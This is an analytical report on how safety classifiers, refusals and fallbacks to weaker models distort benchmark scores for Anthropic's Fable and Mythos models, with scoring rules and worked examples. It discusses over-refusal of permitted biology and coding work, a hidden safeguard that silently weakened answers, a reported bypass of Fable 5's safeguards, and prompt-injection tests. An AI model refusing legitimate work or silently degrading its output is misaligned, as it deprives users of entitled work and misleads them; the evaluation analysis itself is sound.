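### Blocks partway through a task

LatchBio recorded 10,552 runs of Fable 5.1 across its biology benchmarks. The model refused more often in Pi than in Claude Code on every benchmark the company compared. The largest gap was on SpatialBench-Verified, where it refused 49.3% of the time in Pi and 16.8% in Claude Code. Opus 5, by contrast, refused more often in Claude Code on all benchmarks outside biosecurity.

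Fallback might explain part of this reversal. Claude Code can pass Fable 5.1's flagged biology requests to Opus 5, but it has no fallback for biology requests flagged on Opus 5 itself. LatchBio does not report how it configured fallback, so the harnesses' different prompts could also be the cause. Either way, a refusal rate measured in one harness is not a reliable estimate of the rate in another.

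Fable 5.1 refused all of LatchBio's long-horizon tasks and nearly all of its biosecurity and therapeutics tasks. On one therapeutics benchmark, it answered 7 of 100 tasks. It never refused work on model organisms such as zebrafish and mice, and it seldom refused to write data-processing code. It was much more likely to refuse to interpret variation in the human genome. The tasks it completed were therefore an unrepresentative sample of biology, and LatchBio found it difficult to compare Fable 5.1's ability with Opus 5's.

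On the biosecurity benchmarks, most refusals came almost immediately, which suggests that the classifier reacted to the request. On the other benchmarks, most came after the analysis had begun. The median run with a late refusal had already produced about 1,900 tokens of output and executed four commands. In 40% of these runs, the agent had opened a file in a format that biologists use for gene-activity data. LatchBio infers that the data often triggered the refusal, so a tester could not have predicted these refusals by screening the prompts.

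A block late in a task wastes more work than one at the start. Anthropic tells developers to discard any partial output but still bills them for it. It also says the endpoint will keep refusing until the harness removes or rewrites the turn that triggered the block, or clears the conversation. Clearing the conversation loses nothing at the start of a task, but later it can erase everything the agent has learned. If a data file triggered the block, the agent will then run into the same file again.

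Fallback reduces this loss, but a replacement model that takes over partway through a task is at a disadvantage. When Anthropic's endpoint passes a conversation from Fable to an Opus model, it drops Fable's private reasoning from the history because Opus models cannot read it. The Opus model then has to finish a plan without all the reasoning behind it, using only the remaining steps and tokens. If the block had come on the first request, the Opus model would have had the full allowance and could have made its own plan.

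With some graders, a late block lowers the score less than an early one. The tests for the login repair check the files as they are when the agent stops, so a block after the correct edit doesn't affect the result, while a block on the first request leaves the flaw in place. Many of LatchBio's tasks, however, need a final answer, such as a count or an estimate, which a half-finished analysis doesn't provide.

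The classifiers also have more opportunities to fire during long tasks, just as auto mode has more chances to wrongly block an action. This could have contributed to LatchBio's 100% refusal rate on long tasks.

### Refusal rates across eight models

In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in the same harness, Codex in fully autonomous mode, with five runs on each of 20 web-security challenges. In the easiest setting, they measured each model's proficiency in one configuration and its refusal rate in another, then calculated utility as proficiency × (1 − refusal rate).

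| Model | Refusal rate | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 13% |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% | 2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 99% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex (each) | 100% | 0% |

A model's approximate proficiency is its utility divided by the share of challenges it accepted. This is about 85% for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so refusals account for almost the whole gap between their utility scores of 74% and 13%. Nemotron and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, but Nemotron accepted nearly every challenge and failed, while GPT-5.2 refused them all.

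The ranking by refusal rate changed in a setting that resembled production websites. Six of the eight models refused at most 5% of the time, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which never refused here but had always refused in the easy setting. GPT-5.2 still refused 62% of the time and GPT-5.1 Codex 21%. A tester therefore cannot use a model's refusal rate on one benchmark to correct its score on another, even in the same field and harness.

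Jones and colleagues did not separate provider blocks from model refusals. The responses from GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 included reasons, such as a reference to a US computer-crime law, which suggests that the models themselves were refusing. GPT-5.1 Codex returned the same short apology every time, which could have come from either the model or a provider block.

### A safeguard that left no record

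All these refusals leave a record in the log, even if it is hard to classify. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, one of its safeguards left no record. It applied to requests for help building frontier language models, such as work on training infrastructure or AI chip design. In the original wording, which Interconnects reproduces, Fable 5 would still answer them, but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness without telling the user. The possible methods included prompt modification, steering vectors (which shift the model's internal activations) and parameter-efficient fine-tuning (which trains a small set of additional or existing weights).

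In a statement quoted by Willison, Anthropic later said that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it for its limits, so it has to be robust. It said an invisible one could target requests more narrowly, with very few false positives, so it could release the model sooner. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, objected that he could no longer trust the model when building his own models. Two days after the launch, Anthropic announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. It told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologized.

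Weakened answers are harder for testers to handle than refusals. Each affected trial contains a complete response from the requested model and no refusal code, so testers cannot pick it out to count or exclude it. Repeating the task does not help, because the same safeguard is likely to weaken every attempt, and the average will be too low by a similar amount. Testers cannot identify the cause from the transcript either. Anthropic says that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures, which a tester would naturally attribute to the model.

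Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune. The share could have been far higher on a benchmark of AI research tasks, which researchers use to look for evidence that models are speeding up AI development. To detect any loss in score, a tester would have had to run the same tasks on the same model without the safeguard, but Anthropic had given Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted partners.

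## How far apart are scores of the same model with and without safeguards?

Few outside testers could run Mythos 5, but Anthropic ran some benchmarks on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before releasing them in June 2026. The two models have the same weights, the numbers a model learns during training, so a difference between their scores should come from the safeguards or from chance. Anthropic tested Fable 5 with its production safeguards and the fallback to Opus 4.8 turned on, while Mythos 5's results are close to unrestricted scores.

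Anthropic chose which benchmarks to run both with and without safeguards. Its June summary gives both scores for only four, and none of them mainly tests security or biology.

| Benchmark | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 minus Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% | 0.3 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | 95% | 88.6% | 0.5 points |
| OSWorld-Verified | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% | 0 |
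| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% | 3.7 points |

SWE-bench Pro is the best evidence that safeguards can leave a score almost unchanged. Opus 4.8 scores 11.1 points below Mythos 5 there, so frequent fallbacks to Opus 4.8 would have noticeably lowered Fable 5's score. Fable 5 lost only 0.3 points, which is about what one would expect if Opus 4.8 had done 3% of the work.

The tie on OSWorld-Verified, which tests whether a model can operate a desktop computer, is weaker evidence. Opus 4.8 scores only 1.6 points below Mythos 5, so even if it had handled a quarter of the tasks, Fable 5 would have lost only about 0.4 points. A small gap can mean either that the classifiers seldom fired or that the fallback model was nearly as good.

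### The Terminal-Bench gap

The gap between the two scores equals the share of trials that the safeguards interrupt, multiplied by the average loss on those trials. Of the four benchmarks, Anthropic published that share only for Terminal-Bench 2.1, where it was 20.9%. If the other trials were unaffected, the 3.7-point gap means the interrupted trials lost about 18 points on average (3.7 ÷ 0.209).

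That loss is much larger than a change of model alone should cause. Across the whole benchmark, Opus 4.8 scored only 5.3 points below Mythos 5. If Opus 4.8 had done a random 20.9% of the trials from the start, the loss would have been 0.209 × 5.3, or 1.1 points, and Fable 5 would have scored about 86.9%.

The trial counts are small. Anthropic ran Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 five times on each of 89 tasks, or 445 trials per model. If it did the same for Fable 5, which is consistent with the percentages, the classifiers interrupted 93 trials. The 3.7-point gap would then amount to 16 or 17 extra failures, while about five would be expected from a simple change of model.

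One possible explanation is that the interrupted tasks were not typical. The classifiers flag work that resembles hacking, and Mythos 5 may be furthest ahead of Opus 4.8 on that work. This could explain the whole gap, but only if the lead were heavily concentrated, with the interrupted fifth of the trials containing 70% of it and the two models only about 2 points apart on everything else.

Switching models may also have lowered scores, because Opus 4.8 took over these tasks after part of the time had been used. Anthropic later described the older versions of Terminal-Bench as very sensitive to time limits. If the interrupted tasks were typical, switching would have to lower scores by about 12 points, on top of the 5.3 lost by using a weaker model. But some switches may have helped, because Opus 4.8 started from a stronger model's early work.

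The third possible explanation is chance. If all the trials were independent, the 3.7-point gap would have a standard error of 2.3 points and a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 8. The loss on an interrupted trial could then be anywhere from −4 to 39 points, which includes 5.3. This calculation somewhat overstates the noise because both configurations attempted the same tasks, and a task that a model always passes or always fails adds no variation between runs.

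The safeguards probably lowered the score, since Opus 4.8 is the weaker model, but the 18-point figure is too uncertain to use as an estimate of a block's effect. Anthropic could reduce the uncertainty by publishing Mythos 5's pass rate on the tasks where the classifiers interrupted Fable 5.

### Cybersecurity tests

Anthropic published no cybersecurity scores for Fable 5. It reported that the classifiers fired consistently on every cyber test it tried, and concluded that Fable 5 would perform almost identically to Opus 4.8. Its most specific evidence comes from ExploitBench, where nearly every run triggered the safeguards. ExploitBench tests whether a model can build attacks on 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser, and its grader awards up to 16 flags for progress from a first crash to full control.

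If Anthropic is right, the difference between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 approximates the effect of the safeguards.

| Test | What the score counts | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 | Trials that end in a full working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% | 79.6 points |
| ExploitBench | Available flags captured | 78% | 40% | 38 points |
| OSS-Fuzz | Targets where the model at least gains a way to write to memory | 32.4% | 18.2% | 14.2 points |
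| CyberGym | Known vulnerabilities reproduced from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% | 5.7 points |

The loss varies from 6 to 80 points, even though the classifiers trigger consistently on all four tests. It is largest on tasks that require a finished attack. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 often gained partial control of the program but rarely turned it into a working exploit. On CyberGym, both models can usually reproduce the known flaw, so a fallback on every task would lower the score only slightly.

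Opus 4.8's scores are only a rough guide to what a Fable 5 customer would get. On ExploitBench, the classifiers tended to fire partway through a run, so Opus 4.8 would take over work that a stronger model had begun, which could raise Fable 5's score slightly above the Opus figure. But Anthropic turned off all safeguards for its ExploitBench results, apparently including those on Opus 4.8. The ordinary version of Opus 4.8 has its own cyber classifiers, and Anthropic directs security professionals to a verification program for fuller access. A customer outside that program would probably score lower than the table suggests. Without a fallback, a run would keep only the flags that Fable 5 had captured before the block.

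ProgramBench shows that a classifier can affect a test unrelated to attacks. The agent receives a compiled program and its documentation and must write new source code that behaves the same way. In June, Anthropic gave no separate Fable 5 score because its cyber classifiers block the rebuilding of compiled programs. Mythos 5 passed 84–93% of the hidden tests and Opus 4.8 passed 79–88%, so falling back to Opus 4.8 on every task would have lowered the score by roughly 5 points.

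By September, Anthropic was publishing ProgramBench scores for the Fable models, with 86.3% for Fable 5 and 87.6% for its successor, Fable 5.1. It did not explain the change or report how often the safeguards fired. More precise classifiers may have let the task through, since the September safeguards block searching compiled programs for vulnerabilities, and the task is to rebuild a program. Without a fallback rate, readers cannot tell how much of the work the Fable models did themselves.

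### A stricter classifier in July

The effect of safeguards on performance can change while the model stays the same. On June 12, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the US government placed export controls on them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the controls followed a report from Amazon researchers who had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in more than 99% of cases and restored Fable 5 on July 1. It acknowledged that the new classifier would also flag more benign requests during routine coding and debugging.

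The AI data company Mercor tested Fable 5 in June and again in July, after the re-release. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports a July score of 54.8% on APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, about 10 points lower than in June. On the Integration half of the benchmark, the score fell from 61.33% to 59.33%. On the Observability half, where the agent debugs software from a live system's logs and measurements, it fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. The July total is the average of the two halves, and the same calculation gives a June total of 65.5%. Observability accounts for about nine-tenths of the drop.

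The 19-point fall is unlikely to be due to chance. The percentages are consistent with 300 attempts in each half, which would make the fall about five times its standard error and put the 2-point change on Integration well within the noise. A general decline in the model is also unlikely, because Fable 5 scored 43.6% in June and 43.3% in July on APEX-Agents, Mercor's benchmark of professional-services work, and met 59.2% of the grading criteria both times. The loss appeared in the kind of work where Anthropic had predicted more false alarms.

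Mercor does not report how many requests the classifier blocked or whether a fallback was switched on in its runs, and what the result implies depends on both. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3% on APEX-SWE, 20.2 points below Fable 5's June score. If Opus 4.8 took over every blocked task and did as well on those tasks as on the whole benchmark, it must have done about half of all the work to lower the total by 10.7 points. That share would be smaller if switching models hurt performance a lot. If blocked attempts scored zero instead, the classifier would have had to stop only about 16% of all attempts, or 28% in the Observability half.

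Fable 5 already had safeguards in June, so Mercor's result measures the effect of tightening them. The full gap between Fable 5 and an unrestricted model on these tasks was probably larger. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a post on a developer's blog, paddo (2026) says that BridgeBench, another outside benchmark, also reran its tests in July and found that the model was the same but a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. An outside tester can observe fallbacks but cannot inspect the weights, so the finding that the model was the same depends on Anthropic's word.

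### A looser one in August

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because it judged that the model could give substantial help to someone developing a biological weapon. On August 7, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained classifier that reduced biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% across its products. Most of the improvement was in everyday questions, such as how to interpret a lab result. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, which by then was Opus 5.

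Anthropic gave no benchmark scores from before and after the change. The score on a test built from patients' questions could have moved most of the way to the Mythos 5 score, while the score on one built from drug research might hardly have moved. In LatchBio's runs, the later Fable 5.1 still refused nearly all of the therapeutics tasks, which is consistent with this expectation. Fallbacks among customers fell by 85%, but fallbacks on a biology benchmark may not have fallen by the same amount.

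The loss from biology fallbacks may still be small when another model answers. On BioMysteryBench, Anthropic scored Mythos 5 at 83.9% on one set of problems and 46.1% on a harder set, while Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% and 40%. Sending every problem to Opus 4.8 would have lowered the score by about 4 points on the first set and 6 on the second, not counting any loss from switching models.

### Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

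Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, again with identical weights. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a new set of 66 tasks, Anthropic scored Mythos 5.1 at 60.9% and Fable 5.1 at 55.8%, running both in a stripped-down mode of Claude Code. The older pair scored 45% and 42%.

paddo concludes from the published standard errors, of about 2 points per model, that the 5.1-point gap is real. The evidence is a little weaker than that. With 660 trials of Mythos 5.1 and 990 of Fable 5.1, the gap is about twice its own standard error, so the true difference could be anything from near zero to 10 points. The gap does have the expected sign, however, and Anthropic itself attributes it to safeguards. In a footnote that paddo quotes, the company blames tasks on which its "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards" intervened. That wording suggests that Anthropic ran the test before it finished improving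 the classifiers, so the version it released may have lost fewer points.

According to paddo, none of the tasks involve cybersecurity, so the classifiers must have fired on things like graphics-chip code and formal proofs. Anthropic's description emphasizes those subjects, along with computational biology and physics simulation, but it doesn't list all 66 tasks, and a few could involve security.

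It is also uncertain what happened to the blocked trials. paddo assumes that Opus 4.8 took over, but on two other benchmarks in the same release, OSWorld 2.0 and AutomationBench, Fable 5.1 scored zero on any task where the safeguards intervened. If Anthropic scored Terminal-Bench 4.0 the same way, blocks on about 8% of trials would produce the whole gap. If Opus 4.8 took over and passed some of the blocked trials, the safeguards must have blocked a larger share.

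Anthropic again published only Mythos scores for cybersecurity and concluded that Fable would match Opus 4.8. Mythos 5.1 produced a working exploit in 98% of the Firefox trials, up from 88.4% for Mythos 5. The fallback model was still Opus 4.8, which scored 8.8%, so the implied gap between Mythos and Fable grew from 80 points to 89. If the vendor keeps the same fallback, a better model widens the gap even when the classifiers are no stricter.

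Fallbacks also affect safety scores. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1, with its production safeguards on, against attackers who plant hostile instructions in the material an agent reads. In one coding test that paddo describes, 64% of requests fell back to another model, and all the successful attacks came from that model's responses rather than the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 wrote. But the classifiers had sent the most suspicious requests to the fallback model, so the test doesn't show whether Fable 5.1 would have resisted the attacks that succeeded. In Anthropic's broader behavior tests, Fable 5.1 with fallbacks was slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the older models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused.

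Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out in November. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives scores for both models on one benchmark, Terminal-Bench-Science, which consists of scientific research tasks at the command line. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The standard errors on this benchmark were about 4 points for the previous models, so the 0.7-point difference is indistinguishable from zero.

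In the same comparison table, Fable scores include safeguards unless otherwise noted, but three entries in the Fable 5.2 column are scores for Mythos 5.2. Two are for cybersecurity tests and one is for a protein design test. For example, the column lists 89.6% for rediscovering known vulnerabilities, which an ordinary Fable 5.2 customer should not expect to match.

### OpenAI and Google

Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have published a comparable pair of scores. The closest is in Anthropic's table, which lists a score of 61% for GPT-6 Cyber on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test. The other rows list OpenAI's general model, GPT-6 Astra. There is no GPT-6 Astra score on CyScenarioBench, and the table does not indicate whether the two models share weights. Each company's models were also tested on different CyScenarioBench tasks, so GPT-6 Cyber's score can't be compared with those of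 Anthropic's models either. The table gives no score for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the cybersecurity or protein tests.

Wintermute and colleagues did measure the block rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on routine biology, but a tester can't convert that rate into a loss of score without knowing how many of the blocked tasks the model could have completed. The size of the effect outside Anthropic's models is therefore largely unknown.

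### Where the effect is negligible and where it dominates

Anthropic's safeguards have made little measurable difference to scores on ordinary software repairs and office work. A Fable 5 score on SWE-bench Pro or APEX-Agents is a good estimate of the underlying model's ability, and the choice of harness is likely to matter more than the safeguards. An exception within software engineering was debugging a live system, where the safeguards noticeably lowered scores after the July change.

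On the command-line benchmarks where Anthropic found a gap, the loss has been between 3 and 5 points. This is small compared with the scores but large compared with the differences between competing models. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in Codex. Mythos 5 leads it by 4.6 points and Fable 5 by 0.9. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the safeguards reduced the new model's lead over Opus 5 from 8.6 points to 3.5.

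Safeguards determine most of the result in exploit development. A Fable score on exploit development would mainly measure how good Opus 4.8 is and how early the classifier fires, so it would be nearly useless for tracking the newer model's ability.

The gap on specialist science questions can be very small or very large, depending on what happens after a safeguard blocks a question. Mythos 5 scored 94.1% on GPQA Diamond in Anthropic's own test. Vals AI's score for Fable 5 was about one point lower with fallback and 38 points lower when refusals counted as failures.

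## How should a blocked task be scored?

Vals AI published two scores for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond from the same run, 93% and 56%. Opus 4.8 served as a fallback, and the scores differ only because the higher one gives credit for questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly. On a heavily blocked benchmark, the scoring rule can affect the score more than the choice of model does.

### The options

Suppose a benchmark has N tasks and the vendor's classifiers block B of them. The requested model passes P of the remaining tasks, and a fallback model passes F of the blocked ones.

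| Rule | Score | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Count a block as a failure | P ÷ N | What the requested model gets done alone, with its safeguards on |
| Count the fallback's answer | (P + F) ÷ N | What a customer with that fallback gets done |
| Drop blocked tasks | P ÷ (N − B) | How well the model does on work the classifiers let through |
| Publish them side by side | All three scores and the block rate, B ÷ N | Whichever of these the reader needs |

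Counting blocks as failures suits a customer who uses the API without a fallback, but readers can easily mistake the lost points for a lack of ability. Testers also have to decide how to score unfinished work. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of long professional tasks that gives an agent zero if it refuses and leaves no output, but scores whatever files it has produced if it reaches the five-hour limit. An agent that finished a repair before being blocked would get credit for it if testers treated late blocks like timeouts, but not if they scored every blocked task as zero.

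Counting the fallback's answer gives the requested model credit for another model's work. A vendor with a strong fallback model loses few points however often its classifiers block a task, while a vendor that simply refuses gets no points for blocked tasks. The score also applies only to customers who have the fallback. UK AISI says its Inspect software ignores the fallback option, with a warning, in batch mode or when a tester reaches Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. A tester who misses the warning will unintentionally count blocks as failures.

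Dropping blocked tasks avoids both problems, but it makes the test easier or harder. It can also reward a vendor for blocking more, because a classifier that blocks tasks the model would have failed raises the model's score.

The unrestricted score is (P + M) ÷ N, where M is how many of the B blocked tasks the model would have passed without the classifiers. Nobody can observe M while the classifiers are on, but it must be between 0 and B, so the unrestricted score is between P ÷ N and (P + B) ÷ N. The width of that range is the block rate, B ÷ N, so the block rate is the most useful number to publish beside a score. The range assumes that the safeguards don't affect the tasks they don't block, which would not have been true of Fable 5's original hidden safeguard on AI research.

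### A worked example

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives enough detail to apply every rule. The company ran the model at maximum effort, with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks. Fallbacks had the largest effect on SRE Bench, where they assisted on 195 of 262 tasks. Fable 5.1 scored 22.90% with fallback and 10.69% when Vals AI counted those 195 tasks as failures.

These percentages correspond to 60 and 28 passed tasks. Fable 5.1 therefore passed 28 of the 67 tasks it did alone (42%), and 32 of the 195 fallback-assisted tasks passed (16%). The same calculation works for Terminal-Bench 2.1, where Vals AI counts 267 tasks, presumably three attempts at each of the benchmark's 89.

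| | SRE Bench | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 262 | 267 |
| Tasks with a fallback | 195 (74.4%) | 23 (8.6%) |
| Passed without a fallback | 28 | 211 |
| Passed with a fallback | 32 | 16 |
| Score, blocks as failures | 10.7% | 79.0% |
| Score, fallback counted | 22.9% | 85.0% |
| Score, blocked tasks dropped | 41.8% | 86.5% |
| Possible range of the unrestricted score | 10.7–85.1% | 79.0–87.6% |

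None of the three SRE Bench scores measures Fable 5.1 without classifiers. The 10.7% is correct only if the model would have failed all 195 blocked tasks, and the 22.9% only if it would have passed exactly as many of them as the fallback-assisted runs did. It would probably have passed more, because it is newer and generally stronger than the fallback model, but the figures don't show how many more. The 41.8% is correct only if it would have passed the blocked tasks at the same rate as the others, which would mean about 82 of them. The classifiers block tasks based on content rather than at random, so we can't assume the rates would match.

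The pass rate on the fallback-assisted tasks may be low because the classifiers flagged the harder tasks, because the fallback models are worse at this work, or because taking over partway through hurt their performance. A tester could check the first explanation by running Opus 5 alone on all 262 tasks. If it also did much worse on the 195 blocked tasks than on the other 67, the blocked tasks were probably harder.

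Dropping tasks also makes the score less precise. Vals AI gives a standard error of 2.6 points for the 22.9%. With only 67 tasks left, the standard error rises to about 6 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the 41.8% runs from roughly 31% to 54%.

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the rules give similar scores because there were few fallbacks. If Fable 5.1 would have done at least as well on the blocked attempts as the fallback-assisted runs did, its unrestricted score is between 85.0% and 87.6%. Counting the fallback or dropping the blocked attempts gives a good estimate, but counting the blocked attempts as failures gives a score at least 6 points too low.

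### Dropping tasks changes the test

Classifiers block by subject, so removing the blocked tasks changes the mix of subjects. A hypothetical benchmark has 60 general programming tasks and 40 security tasks. Without safeguards, Model A would pass 54 of the programming tasks and 20 of the security tasks, scoring 74%. Its classifier blocks 30 of the security tasks, and the model passes 5 of the other 10. If the tester drops the blocked tasks, security work falls from 40% of the test to 14%, and A passes 59 of the remaining 70 tasks, scoring 84%.

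Model B has no classifier. It passes 51 programming tasks and 28 security tasks, for a score of 79%. B is the better model on the full benchmark, but A's 84% puts it ahead. Scoring both models on the same 70 tasks may not fix this. If B passes 7 of the 10 remaining security tasks, it scores 83% and is still behind A, because the tester removed the part of the benchmark where B had its advantage.

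The shared set also shrinks as testers add models. If three vendors' classifiers each block a different fifth of the benchmark, only two-fifths of it remains. Adding another model with a strict classifier would change every other model's score, including scores already published.

Readers would learn almost nothing about Fable 5.1's ability in therapeutics from a pass rate that counted only the tasks it completed on LatchBio's benchmarks, even if the tester called that rate a biology score.

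Dropping blocked tasks is still useful for comparing a model with itself. If a tester runs Fable 5.1 with two prompts and removes the same blocked tasks from both runs, the change in subject mix does not favor either prompt. The result applies only to the kind of task that isn't blocked.

### How testers scored Fable 5 in June 2026

Vals AI, Artificial Analysis and the Agents' Last Exam team all tested Fable 5 around its release and allowed Opus 4.8 to answer blocked requests, but they differed in what they published.

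Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) says the fallback mainly affected Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPQA Diamond and two broad academic tests, MMLU Pro and MMMU. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the company published both sets of scores, including 93.18% and 55.56% for GPQA Diamond.

These two numbers narrow down the block rate even without a count of blocked questions. The 37.6-point difference consists of questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so the classifiers blocked at least 37.6% of the benchmark. They blocked at most 44.4%, because Fable 5 answered the other 55.6% correctly. Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered was therefore between 89% and 100%, which makes the 55.56% score almost useless as a measure of how well it knows science.

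Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5 a blended score of 64.9 on its Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks. Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, Fable 5 scored 53% with fallbacks on 9% of the questions. Artificial Analysis disclosed how often fallbacks occurred but not how many of those questions Opus 4.8 got right, so readers cannot calculate the score without fallbacks.

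For Agents' Last Exam, the testers ran Fable 5 in Claude Code, which switched to Opus 4.8 partway through some tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a pass rate of 22.8% on the tasks Fable 5 did alone and 17.6% on those where Claude Code switched models. It gives a composite of 22.0% and reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks.

### Checking the Agents' Last Exam figures

The main table in the paper by Sun and colleagues confirms the composite score, listing Fable 5 in Claude Code at 22.0% overall, with 34.3% on the easiest tier of tasks, 20.9% on the middle tier and 0% on the hardest. It also confirms the overall scores of two other systems in the newsletter's comparison, GPT-5.5 in Codex (24.0%) and Opus 4.8 in Claude Code (15.8%). The table has no separate result for the tasks during which the model was switched.

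The 35% does not fit the other numbers. A composite has to be the average of its two parts, weighted by their sizes. If d is the share of tasks that switched, then

22.8 × (1 − d) + 17.6 × d = 22.0

which gives d = 0.8 ÷ 5.2, or about 15%. Allowing for rounding, the share could be anywhere from 13% to 17%. If 35% of tasks had switched, the composite would have been 21.0%.

Both figures could be correct if they count different things. Sun and colleagues ran some configurations three times, and the share of tasks that switch in at least one run is larger than the share of runs that switch. If 15% of runs switched independently, about 39% of tasks would switch at least once in three runs. This is only a possible explanation, and the repeats for Fable 5 may not have covered the whole benchmark. The 15% figure is better for calculating scores because it is consistent with the published pass rates.

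The public benchmark has 152 tasks, so a 15% share is about 23 tasks. A 17.6% pass rate means about four of them passed, and one more pass would have raised the rate by about 4 points. The 5-point difference between the two groups is therefore weak evidence that switching models hurt performance.

GPT-5.5's results offer a rough check on whether the switched tasks were harder. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 23.8% in the comparison with Fable 5's untouched tasks. If that figure covers only those untouched tasks, GPT-5.5 must have passed about 25% of the switched ones to reach 24.0% overall. The switched tasks would then have been no harder for GPT-5.5 than the rest, and Claude's lower result on them would be due to the weaker model, the switch itself or chance.

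### How the rule changes a ranking

Fable 5 ranked third among the 16 combinations of harness and model in Sun and colleagues' main comparison. If 15% of tasks switched and they had counted those tasks as failures, it would have scored about 19.3% and ranked sixth. If 35% switched, it would have scored 14.8% and ranked tenth, below Opus 4.8 in the same harness. Different estimates of the block rate can therefore affect the result as much as the choice of scoring rule.

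The rule moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th on Vals AI's GPQA Diamond leaderboard. Many models score close together near the top, so even a much smaller penalty would have moved it down many places.

Mixing scoring rules can also make a newer model look worse than its predecessor. In June, Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 80.52% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with fallback. In September, Fable 5.1 scored 85.02% under the same rule, but 79.03% with fallbacks counted as failures. A reader who compared the June score with the stricter September one would see a decline of 1.5 points, although Fable 5.1 scored 4.5 points higher under the same rule.

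Some rankings would probably be the same under any of the rules. On Humanity's Last Exam, Opus 4.8 came second, more than 7 points behind Fable 5, so it scored at most 46%. If Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions about as well as the rest, counting them as failures would lower Fable 5's score by around 4 points to 49%, still in first place. Fable 5 would lose the lead only if Opus 4.8 had answered most of the blocked questions correctly.

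Fable 5's lead on the Intelligence Index was less secure. It scored about 5 points higher than GPT-5.5, the best model from another company. If the 8% of tasks with fallbacks earned the average score of 65%, counting them as failures would remove about 5 points and erase the lead. This estimate is rough because the index does not only measure the share of tasks passed. One component, GDPval-AA, uses Elo ratings, which rank models by how often they win head-to-head comparisons.

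### What a pooled index hides

A large drop on one benchmark may barely change an average across many. In an index of ten equally weighted benchmarks, a fall from 93% to 56% on one of them lowers the index by less than 4 points. An index may also leave out the subjects that the classifiers block most.

The safeguards on Fable 5 had little effect on its overall Vals Index score, which was 75.14% with the fallback and 74.92% with refusals counted as failures. In September, the choice of rule changed Fable 5.1's index score by only 1 point but cut its SRE Bench score by more than half. A customer who needs a model for blocked subjects would learn very little from either index score. Mercor's APEX-SWE total also didn't show how unevenly Fable 5's July loss fell on the two halves of the benchmark.

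A pooled block rate can also mislead because it may weight the benchmarks differently from the score. Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on 9% of questions in Humanity's Last Exam and in AA-Omniscience, its own test of factual knowledge, but on only 2% of the real-world work tasks in GDPval-AA. Humanity's Last Exam has about 2,500 questions and the original GDPval about 200 tasks, so a rate pooled over all tasks mostly reflects the larger benchmarks. If every task in a small benchmark were blocked, the pooled rate would rise only slightly, but the fallback model would produce that benchmark's entire share of the index.

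The fallback rate also depends on whether it is measured in tasks or tokens. For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis reported that fallback models produced about 4% of the output tokens across the index. This is not comparable with the 8% figure for Fable 5, which is a share of tasks. Suppose an index has 90 long tasks that use 50,000 output tokens each and 10 short questions that use 5,000 each, and only the 10 short questions fall back. The fallback model then handles 10% of the tasks but produces only about 1% of the tokens. The difference between 8% and 4% therefore does not show that blocks became less frequent.

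### What counts as a blocked task

All the rules depend on B, and testers can count it in different ways. Vals AI counts a task as blocked if a fallback assisted with it at all. The strict rule therefore fails a task whether it was blocked on the first request or flagged once after Fable 5.1 had done nearly everything. This makes 10.69% a conservative estimate for SRE Bench, because Fable 5.1 might have passed a few of the tasks that were blocked after the work was done if Vals AI had rerun the benchmark without any fallback.

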